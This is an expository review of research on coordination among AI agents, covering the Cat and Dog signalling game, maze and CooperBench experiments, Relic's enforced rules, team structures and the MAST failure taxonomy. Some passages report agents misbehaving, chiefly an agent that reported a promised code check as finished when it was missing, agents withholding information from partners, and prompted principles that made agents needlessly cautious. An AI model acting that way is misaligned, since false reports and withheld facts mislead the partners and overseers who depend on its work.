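Much of the older evidence comes from a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points for each soup they deliver. Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), trained agents in self-play, then paired them with people. The agents did very well with copies of themselves and considerably worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human play built from recorded games did better with people.

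Later methods mostly varied the training partners. Fictitious Co-Play (2021) trains a population of agents separately, saves both partly trained and finished versions, and then trains a new agent with all of them. Because these partners differ in their conventions and skill, the new agent cannot rely on any one convention or skill level.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that more than 700 papers have studied zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, and that almost all of them keep the kitchen fixed. Their method varies the kitchen and the partner together, and trains the agent to predict what will happen next, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. They had 73 people play with the agent in two kitchens it had never seen. It earned more than agents trained with any of the five rival methods,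 and the players rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler game, in which two agents had to meet at the same goal. Agents that had trained on many maps, but only with copies of themselves, did well on new maps. When the partner was also new, they scored about half as much as agents that had trained with varied maps and varied partners. Broad experience of the task therefore did not make up for a lack of experience with different partners.

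Wang and colleagues instead train an agent to adapt. It reads a record of its earlier games with the current partner and predicts the best response to that partner's habits. In their tests, it improved within a few games and outscored methods that rely on varied training partners alone. But the record is empty at the start, so an agent that gets only one attempt must make it when it knows least about its partner. The river authority could avoid this by holding a rehearsal, if it has time.

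An agent must also act on what it has learned about its partner. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, study language-model agents that correctly identify what a partner is doing but still carry on with a plan that no longer fits, such as fetching an onion that the partner is already fetching. They built an agent that drops its plan only when its partner's actions contradict its estimate of what the partner is doing. Agents using simpler rules could score similarly, but only by replanning more than 100 times per episode, roughly a hundred times as often as theirs.

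### The Cat and Dog game

A pair of cooks can fail because of bad timing or navigation as well as bad coordination, so their failures are hard to interpret. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested language models on very small games that each isolate one difficulty. In Cat and Dog, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. They share one score, play once, and cannot talk.

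| Alice's choice | What Bob learns | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Bail out | Nothing; the game ends | 1 |
| Remove the wall | Which animal it is | 5 (a cost of 5, then 10 for a correct guess) |
| Turn the light on, or leave it off | Only whether the light is on | 10 if Bob guesses right, −10 if he guesses wrong, 0.5 if he bails out |

The players score 10 every time if both know that "on" means cat, or if both know that it means dog. The rules favour neither meaning.

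Suppose Bob always guesses, and let m be the probability that his reading of the light matches Alice's. Signalling then earns

10m − 10(1 − m) = 20m − 10

on average. This exceeds the sure 5 from removing the wall only if m is above 75%. With no shared convention m is 50%, and signalling earns nothing on average. Bob may also be cautious. Guessing beats his 0.5 for bailing out only if he is more than 52.5% sure of the animal, so a Bob who knows of no convention should bail out, and then Alice's signal earns 0.5. If Bob guesses nine times in ten and otherwise bails out, m has to exceed 77.5%.

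Consider three agents. Two are signallers, one using "on" for cat and the other using "on" for dog. The third is more cautious. As Alice it always removes the wall, and as Bob it bails out if it sees only a light. The signallers each score 10 in self-play but −10 in cross-play with each other. The cautious agent scores only 5 in self-play. With either signaller it earns 5 in one role and 0.5 in the other, for a cross-play score of 2.75. A supplier who looked only at self-play would sell one of the signallers. A buyer who didn't know which signaller the partner would be should prefer the cautious agent, since a signaller would average 0.

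### What language models did

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A code agent reads the rules and writes a program that can play both roles. A text agent gets one role and chooses its move on its turn. The researchers explained cross-play in the prompts and told both kinds of agent to aim for a high cross-play score.

The table gives the average scores of code agents in Cat and Dog. Removing the wall would have earned a score of 5 with any partner who then guessed the visible animal.

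| Model | One program playing both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Mean | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Programs paired with a different model's program did slightly worse on average than guessing. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each seem to have used one convention nearly every time, so each model's programs agreed with one another but clashed with other models' programs. Claude Opus 4.5's programs mostly clashed even with one another. Each figure in the middle column comes from three pairs of programs, so those figures are only a rough guide. The other gap is too large for the small number of pairs to explain.

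Text agents had similar trouble. When Grok 4.1 Fast played both roles, it averaged −0.75 and failed in 53% of games. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 and failed in 9%. In one game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then settled on "on" for cat. GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as a warning and guessed dog. Several models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob couldn't infer the animal from the light.

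Hayler and colleagues suggest that the models were averse to the immediate downside of removing the wall, and so rationalised adopting some convention by calling it natural. This behaviour could come from failing to notice that no convention existed or from reasoning poorly about the partner, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two.

### Changes of wording and language

Making the light red or blue instead of on or off doesn't change the payoffs, so the best strategy stays the same. But GPT models removed the wall more often after this change, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, two smaller models that had played the original game almost perfectly, removed it less often. A German translation made Qwen3-14B more likely to bail out as Alice.

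Many code agents put each set of options in order and matched them by position. Some put "on" first and matched it with "cat". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which matched "off" with "cat". Alphabetical order is no safer, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German, the reverse of the English order. Two agents that read the same flood manual in different languages could therefore disagree even if both read it correctly.

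Labels can also help. In a small card game with a safe payoff of 8, programs by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, because nearly all of them paired action A with card 1 and action C with card 2. An agent trained to ignore labels would have taken the safe 8. But in a variant where only the opposite pairing could score 10 every time, the average fell to 6.48, because some programs switched to that pairing and others kept to alphabetical order. In another game, the players had to choose between a lever that paid slightly more and a lever marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs and Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, though either policy would work if every agent followed it.

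### Stronger models and longer reasoning

More capable models do not reliably coordinate better. Qwen3-14B beat Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model from the same family with about a trillion parameters. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, while the newer and generally more capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6% to 11% of the time.

The effect of reasoning effort (how much text a model may produce before it answers) also varied. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, apparently because longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to invent a shared convention. Grok 4.1 Fast's scores also fell, but by less than the margin of error. Longer reasoning helped newer models. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort, but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 49%. These results don't show whether the problem will disappear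 as models improve.

Text agents did worse when Hayler and colleagues told them that their partner was an identical copy, although one might expect two copies of a model to do better by reasoning that the other will think the same way. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, and instead turned the light on for either animal.

The results are better in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which had copies of 13 models play one-shot games without communication. The paper compares each pair's result with a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven kinds of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna came close in four. This baseline is fairly low because, when a game has several symmetric equilibria, the paper uses the worst one.

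Smaller models did well where both players gain from making the same choice, but several did very badly where the players had to choose differently. This may partly explain why the results differ from those in Cat and Dog. Two copies that both lean towards option A will succeed if the task is to match, but in Cat and Dog they have different roles and have to agree on what a signal means. If two copies of the routing agent plan evacuations from opposite banks of the river, they need to send people down different roads, and a shared preference for the widest road could jam it.

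The smaller models generally did worse in games between two teams of two or three agents than in two-player games. When each agent had three options, most models fell below the equilibrium baseline in nearly every game. Sinishaw and colleagues did not run the two frontier models in teams, because of the cost.

### Written principles

Developers who can't agree on every convention might still agree on how their agents should behave when there is none. Hayler and colleagues propose a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that every developer puts in its agent's prompt. Their hand-written version tells the agent to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The agent checks for this by considering whether an equivalent convention could replace the one it has in mind, and whether the two players' roles could be swapped. Zero-shot coordination allows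 this kind of prior agreement because the text doesn't mention cats, dogs or lights.

In Cat and Dog it worked very well. Both text agents that had played with their own copies rose to a steady score of 5. For programs by different models, the average score rose from −0.51 to 4.46. In a later test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 as text agents, every pairing scored exactly 5 with no failures, though each played only five games. Examples of good coordination from other games helped much less.

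Elsewhere the gains were smaller. Across nine games, the text reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It clearly improved the results of code agents in only two games. It did not raise text agents' scores in a reduced version of Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints about them.

The principles can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game related to Cat and Dog, players can establish a convention in the first rounds and use it afterwards. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100 without the principles, but with them it took the safe option in every round and scored 50. In the card game where different models already shared an alphabetical convention, the principles lowered cross-play scores from 9.53 to 7.10 because they discouraged a signal that would have worked.

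The principles had a different drawback in another game, in which two players have to cross a fragile bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. With the principles, the share of failed games for Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 14% to 30%, as each player waited for the other to go. Yet its average score improved from about −150 to −16. A collapse loses 1,000 points, so the new failures must have been delays rather than collapses. Whether a deadlock is better than a collapse depends on the task, since a deadlock may be a nuisance on a bridge but could also be a disaster when a dam is filling up.

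Hayler and colleagues also had a language model search for better principles by trial and error. The resulting text is about a third as long as the hand-written one and tells agents to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have. It worked better than the hand-written version for Grok 4.1 Fast in self-play, and gave modest gains when different models were paired.

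### When the partners can talk

In Cat and Dog, Alice isn't allowed to tell Bob what the light means, which would be the obvious solution. But the agents in the dam case can send each other messages. In their maze study, Davidson and colleagues found that most models did worse in pairs than alone. The partners could talk freely, so the results show how much talking helps.

Each maze was a six-by-six grid. Each partner received a copy with about half of the cells hidden, and the two copies together gave the full map. The partners had to agree on every move, had up to 50 turns, and could write their messages in any format. Another language model extracted the route from the conversation, and the route was scored in whichever of many coordinate systems gave the best result. As a control, each model also solved mazes alone from the two half-maps. Only about a third of models did worse with the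 half-maps than with one full map, so splitting the information did not account for the whole drop in performance when models worked in pairs.

In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave positions as row then column, without saying so, and the second read them as column then row. Checking the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) could not reveal the mistake, because these points are the same in either order. The mistake mattered as soon as they discussed (1,2) and (2,1), and by then both were confident that they shared a map. Agents can guard against this by checking a convention with an example that the two readings would treat differently. If the forecasting agent sends the routing agent a numeric date as a test, 4 May would show whether they put the day and month in the same order, whereas 5 May would be read correctly either way.

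The opening message had a large effect. When o3, a strong model at the time, went first, it set out a coordinate system, gave its full map, fixed the starting position and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, it explained little beyond what the symbols meant, although it could solve the mazes alone. The pair scored 0.77 on average when o3 opened and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, where 1 means reaching the goal and getting closer earns partial credit. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its style and proposed moves one at a time without first working out the whole map.

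Davidson and colleagues then tested the opening separately, using what they call relay inference. They let o3 begin a conversation with a weak model, then replaced o3 with another copy of the weak model. One message from o3 substantially improved the result. That message could not have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only its own half of the map. Starting with two weak models and replacing one with o3 worked less well, and the longer the weak models had talked before the switch, the less o3 could improve the result. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of conversations because the researchers changed the opening themselves.

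The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may open conversations better by default. The order effect still suggests a simple measure for an assembled system: have the strongest agent write the first message. An orchestrator may do this already. But if agents from two organisations find each other through a directory, as A2A allows, whichever has a question first will open the conversation, even if it is the weaker agent.

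### A team with a billion steps of practice

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests longer cooperation than mazes require. It uses ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some tasks need two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. Others need one agent to start and another to finish within a short time. The game generates these requirements afresh each time, so an agent can't memorise them.

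The researchers compared 13 language models, none trained on the game, with agents that had learned it together by reinforcement learning (trial and error to raise a score). Each score in the table is a percentage of the highest possible reward of its kind, at the hardest of three settings.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
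| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Trained together, 100 million steps | 12.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained together, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Three people, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

On coordination, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost exactly matched the team with a billion steps of practice. This is impressive for a general model, although both missed more than four fifths of the available reward. The human participants were three of the paper's authors, who had reached only step 455 of a possible 10,000, so a higher score is clearly possible. GPT-5.4 was close to Gemini on ordinary tasks but far behind on coordination, which confirms that skill at ordinary tasks does not guarantee skill at coordination.

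Each language-model team consisted of three copies of one model, so Gemini's score is a self-play score and doesn't show that it coordinates with strangers as well as a trained team coordinates with itself. Tessera and colleagues also tried mixed teams, though only six. All six did worse on coordination than the average of their members' single-model teams, by 3.3 percentage points, even though most did slightly better on ordinary tasks. Coordination also depended on which model played which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0 with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 with Gemini as the miner, against an expected 11.9.

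Communication accounted for most of Gemini's success at coordination. Without its messages, its coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8 to 11.6. Gemini's messages were also more useful than Gemma's, since 36% of them dealt with timing, compared with 22% of Gemma's.

### What shared training supplies

A capable newcomer can learn some of what a team learns in training by reading it. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.7% on coordination in ALEM when it had only the rules of the underlying game, and 8.8% when it also had the rules for joint tasks and saw cues about them during play. Agents that train for a billion steps presumably learn many such facts slowly, through practice. For the dam, these would include how long the gates take to open and which stage needs whose output.

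A convention is different because it is a fact about the partner, not the task. Alice can't work out which meaning Bob has in mind just by thinking about the wall and the light. She has to learn it from joint training, prior agreement, a message, or Bob's past behaviour. General ability helps her notice that she lacks this information and choose among these sources. The models in Cat and Dog often failed to do this, but o3 did it well in its opening messages.

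Agents that train together also learn how their partners fail, including how often one misreads a map, how long it takes to reply, and whether it will object to a bad instruction. Written rules are a poor substitute for this knowledge, because suppliers may not have it about their own agents, let alone about a pairing that has never existed. In the maze study, o3 could veto any move, but its pairs with weaker models still did worse than two copies of o3. A forecasting agent that had worked with the routing agent before might have learned to send warnings twice or to ask for a reply. This knowledge is probably the hardest to replace, and I know of no experiment that isolates its effect.

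Joint training does not guarantee coordination either. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a team that coordinated well in training can stop doing so when objectives or roles change, and that more training cannot make up for a communication channel the team lacks while working. They are writing about centrally monitored systems, such as warehouse robots, and exclude zero-shot coordination, but the point also applies to the dam. If the rainfall doubles in the third hour, even agents with years of practice together need a way to tell each other that the plan has changed.

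## Dividing one task among several agents

The players in Cat and Dog had to cooperate because the rules split the information between them. The river authority may be able to choose between giving all five stages of the dam plan to one capable agent and giving each stage to a specialist. Specialists can work in parallel, and each has to master only one job. But dividing the work has drawbacks even when every agent is good at its part.

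Some context is always lost when one agent hands work to another. An agent that plans a reservoir's releases alone may notice early on that the upstream gauge sometimes sticks, and it still has that observation in its working text when it sets the schedule. If a separate forecasting agent passes on only a table of flows, the scheduling agent won't know about the gauge. A message is nearly always shorter than the work behind it, so the sender has to guess what the receiver will need.

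The agents also come to work from different information about the situation. If the forecasting agent revises the peak flow just after the routing agent has copied the old figure, both can work correctly from then on and still plan for different peak flows. A task can also be missed because each agent expects another to do it. The routing agent may leave the riverside hospital to whoever drafts the orders, while the drafting agent assumes that the routes already cover it. A single agent might forget the hospital, but not because it assumed another agent had remembered it.

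### The coordination gap

The coordination gap is the fall in success when a task that one agent can do alone goes to two or more agents instead:

coordination gap = S(one agent) − S(team),

where S is the share of tasks done correctly. If one agent succeeds on 50% of tasks and a pair succeeds on 25%, the gap is 25 percentage points, or half of the single agent's success. The gap is negative if the team does better. Its size depends on the rules of the comparison, especially on whether the team may use more computing than the single agent.

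*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between paired and solo agents on 652 programming tasks. Each task is to add two features to a real open-source program. The features usually involve the same parts of the code, but the researchers wrote a joint solution to prove that they are compatible. In the paired version, each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the program, though the two can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes. In the solo version, one agent gets both features.

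Two copies of GPT-5 working together succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of one copy working alone. The result was about the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all five models in the study, pairs did 30% worse on average than single agents. Both agents in each pair ran the same model, so these figures don't include any further loss from mixing models.

The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. This is partly because a single agent nearly always fails on hard tasks, so a pair cannot do much worse. On easy tasks, the agents may have effort to spare for coordination. An authority that rehearses its team on an easy flood scenario could therefore see almost no gap and wrongly conclude that the team works well together.

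### Why the pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues found that removing the agents' message tool did not significantly change success rates, although agents had been spending up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages did reduce merge conflicts, in which two agents change the same lines in incompatible ways. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines neatly but never discussed the parameter values their parts needed.

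The conflict rate was 29.4% for pairs whose first turn contained a plan and 51.5% for other pairs. This fits the maze study, in which a strong opening message helped weak partners, but the evidence here is weaker because the plans were not randomly assigned. Pairs with conflicts also had a higher ratio of questions to plans, probably because agents ask more questions when they are already having problems.

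The researchers then read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. They attributed 42% of the failures to wrong expectations, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication. The order of the causes could easily differ in another sample this small.

In a typical case of wrong expectations, one agent announced where it would insert a new function, and its partner received this information but carried on as if the function would not exist. In a case of broken commitment, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it as finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner could not have known, because it had no access to the first agent's copy. In a case of poor communication, one agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

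Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the wrong expectations. Developers teach models to resist claims they cannot verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent working on its own copy can't verify anything its partner reports about the other copy, so it may ignore the partner. The experiments do not test this explanation.

Successful pairs sometimes got around the problem by confirming a division of roles on both sides, reserving exact ranges of lines, or choosing between two fully specified plans. In the dam case, "I'll send routes for the four eastern districts by 15:10, based on forecast version 3" is more useful to the drafting agent than "I'll send the routes soon", because the agent then knows what to wait for and can notice if the wrong thing arrives.

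### Relic

*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports a two-agent team that no longer did worse than one agent. The system turns recurring problems into rules that the software enforces. An agent proposes a rule and cites the problem that prompted it. If the rule passes validation and approval, the harness uses it to decide which work comes first, who must review each piece of work, and what evidence that work needs. The agents can later revise or retire the rule.

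In one long software project, repeated failures at the interfaces between program parts led a team of agents to adopt a rule at step 21 of 336. An agent that changed an interface had to compare the change with the written specification and supply current test results before anyone could approve it. The team later amended the rule twice. It accepted 118 individual changes from its members and merged 76 pull requests (bundles of proposed changes) into the shared program. An ordinary team on the same project accepted 168 individual changes but merged only two pull requests.

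Du and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 in three arrangements on the same 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent given both features solved 26, two ordinary peers solved 13, and two peers with Relic solved 28.

The 15-task difference between Relic and ordinary peers is hard to attribute to chance. Even if the two arrangements overlapped as little as possible in the tasks they solved, a standard paired test would give a probability of only about 3% that chance alone would produce a difference this large. Relic's two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance, which would produce a lead of that size half the time even in the case most favourable to Relic. Relic therefore seems to have closed the gap on these tasks, but the sample cannot show that two agents are better than one.

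It is also unclear which part of Relic closed the gap. The CooperBench version made the agents review each other's changes, test the combined program, and submit one result that both had confirmed. These fixed steps might have closed most of the gap without any learned rules.

A larger comparison has other problems. Relic solved 79.1% of 469 CooperBench tasks, compared with 66.3% for one agent, 59.1% for ordinary peers and 74.4% for a team with a leader. But Relic ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the others on GPT-5.5. Du and colleagues had also excluded 183 tasks as broken, often with good reason. In one set, for example, a parameter was named "compress" in the instructions but "compression" in the hidden test. The exclusions applied to every system, but of the 616 tasks on which Relic had an official result, they removed 17 of Relic's successes and about 40 of each rival's. Before the exclusions,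 Relic and the team with a leader were almost level, at 63.0% and 63.5%.

The rivals' results also cover GPT-5.5, which is newer than the models in the original study. On all 652 tasks, it scored 55.5% alone, 50.5% as two peers and 61.8% as a team with a leader. The gap between working alone and working as peers was five points, smaller than in the original study. Claude Opus 4.6, however, still solved only half as many of the 47 tasks when its work went to ordinary peers. Better models don't automatically remove the gap, and the structure of the team clearly matters.

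### Rules for newcomers

Relic's results on longer projects bear more directly on assembled systems. Du and colleagues ran three models on ten software projects in four arrangements, with three random starts each, for 360 runs in total. They measured the share of groups of related requirements that the final program fully met. A single agent met 8.2%, an ordinary team of eight 16.0%, a more structured team 14.1%, and the structured team with Relic 19.8%. All the scores are low, but here every team beat the single agent. Compared with the single agent, the ordinary team used about 13 times as much text and the structured team without Relic only about a quarter more.

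The researchers also gave rules from earlier projects to fresh agents on new projects. These agents had none of the earlier agents' memories, so they resembled components that have never worked together. They passed 25.4% of tests with no inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. The advantage of enforcement over reading is uncertain (95% interval 0.7 to 15.6 points), but a separate experiment with another model found a similar benefit.

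This is encouraging for a single attempt, since a team with only six hours cannot wait for the same problem to occur several times. The team could reuse rules from rehearsals or earlier floods. But enforcing those rules requires software that can block an agent's action. The river authority can install this software around agents it controls, but probably not around one that a road agency runs.

### Five team structures

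While CooperBench covers one kind of work, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 configurations. The single agent and the teams had the same tools and prompts, and about the same total amount of text to reason with.

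| Structure | How the agents work | Extra turns | Average success | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 0% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without checking them | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns work and checks the results | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
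| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the work, and agents can also message one another | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Trace-level amplification, in the last column, estimates how much extra work arises from coordination failures, based on the text that agents produce during a run. The value of 17.2 for independent teams does not mean that they fail 17 times as often as the single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already fails on more than half of the tasks.

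Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give a slightly lower range, from 0.98 for decentralised teams to 1.18 for independent ones. By either calculation, an unchecked team wastes a great deal of effort on its errors but fails only somewhat more often than one agent. The task-level figure is the relevant one for judging whether the dam plan will be right.

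The averages conceal large differences between benchmarks. The percentages for teams below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
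| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news, another can read company filings and a third can look at operations, while an orchestrator combines their findings. Dividing the work this way raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. But in the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the last. A single agent would look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object. The centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the object, although the recipe took one instant search and every agent could already see the inventory. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up part of the text allowance that the team needed for the task.

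Kim and colleagues rate the two benchmarks as almost equally complex, so difficulty alone does not explain the opposite results. The results seem to depend on whether agents can work on their parts of the task without waiting for one another.

The equal budget makes the comparison fair, but it also affects the results, because every message leaves a team less computing for reasoning. An authority preparing for a single emergency might gladly use more computing, as the ordinary team in Relic's long projects in effect did. Teams might then do better than they did here, if they were limited by computing and not by the order of the steps.

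### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to make the results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. An agent that already does well leaves little for a team to improve, while coordination still adds overhead.

The figure comes from a statistical model of all 260 configurations. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents in that model is proportional to

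0.040 − 0.236z,

where z is the single agent's success measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when z is 0.17, which the researchers convert to about 45%. But the 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. That uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

The second number is uncertain too. It was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks, and they describe it as a directional pattern. The single agent's success remained significant on its own, but that shows only that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams as well, which is not evidence for a threshold.

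The rule was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work, though each combination was tested on only 20 tasks. It was wrong for office tasks, where the single agent succeeded on 62.9% and a decentralised team still did slightly better. The idea behind the rule is plausible, but these results don't support treating 45% as a precise boundary.

The full predictive model explains only about 37% of the variation in success among configurations it was not fitted to. A much simpler version that uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add little. The full model is better at choosing among the five structures, and picks the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. However, those configurations come from the same six benchmarks used to fit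 it, and it had trouble predicting success rates when the researchers held out a whole benchmark. A dam release would also fall outside the six benchmarks, so the model may have similar trouble there.

### Larger and mixed teams

Extra agents may add labor or opinions, but the benefits of both are limited. In a small CooperBench experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent brought its own feature to build, as the benchmark's design suggests, the larger teams also had more work to do, which would explain some of the fall. If features succeed independently, the 68.6% rate for pairs implies 82.8% per feature, and therefore 56.8% for three agents and 47.1% for four. The actual rates were lower, so coordination itself probably became harder.

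Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents on one benchmark. Teams using the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. Teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from more than five agents under an orchestrator, and they peaked at a smaller size when the agents debated. With either model, teams of nine did worse than the best smaller teams.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found no significant fall in failures when a debating team grew from three agents to seven. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often talked a correct minority out of its answer. Better evidence helped much more. When agents could retrieve documents, their failure rate on two sets of questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. The river authority might therefore do better to spend its money on a second rain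 gauge than on four more forecasting agents.

Mixing strong and weak models gives uneven results. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made entirely of the stronger model, while debating teams gained 2 points. In the teams with an orchestrator, strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents beat a team of strong models, 42% to 32%. In the maze study, the strongest agent did the most good by speaking first, but partners in a maze have to build a shared map before they can do anything, whereas an orchestrator on a web research task mainly collects findings.

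### How teams fail

A designer cannot tell from success rates what to repair. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) therefore built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 failure modes into three groups.

| Group | Failure modes | A version in the dam case |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | The routing agent keeps improving its routes because nobody told it when a plan is good enough |
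| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | The forecasting agent knows that a gauge is dead and does not tell the scheduling agent |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly | The checking agent confirms the format of the orders but not their times |

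According to the later conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the researchers developed MAST's failure modes from 150 records of agents at work. People who applied the categories agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The accompanying dataset, *MAD*, contains 1,642 labelled records from seven frameworks for building agent teams. Developers designed the agents in each team to work together, so MAST describes failures that occur even with that advantage.

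A forecasting experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a case similar to the dam plan, in which a chain of agents produced a confident probability because later stages never checked whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. MAST classifies this as inadequate checking. It also covers a case in which criticism from peers eliminated a minority view. A third case, in which agents anchored on a midpoint while trying to reach consensus, did not fit any single mode well.

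Pitre and colleagues collected 3,211 failed debates of this kind among open-weight models, on subjects from medicine to programming, and sorted the failures into six categories. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of the debates and failures of consensus in 83.4%. The first figure is high partly by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered from its mistakes.

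Their comparison with successful debates is more informative. Of 500 debates that reached the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, but agents kept to a wrong framing of the question in 8% of the successes and 60% of the failures. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the labelling of failed debates began with the question of what had gone wrong, while a model that did not know the outcome labelled the successful ones. Even so, the comparison suggests that good teams make mistakes about as often as bad ones but are better at correcting them.

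### Teams with private information

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work for different people or organisations, unlike MAST's teams, which worked for one user. The study covered more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiation. The agents included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, which are much newer than the models in the scaling study. Each agent had its own environment, files and permissions. The agents could exchange only messages, whereas the debaters could generally see one another's answers.

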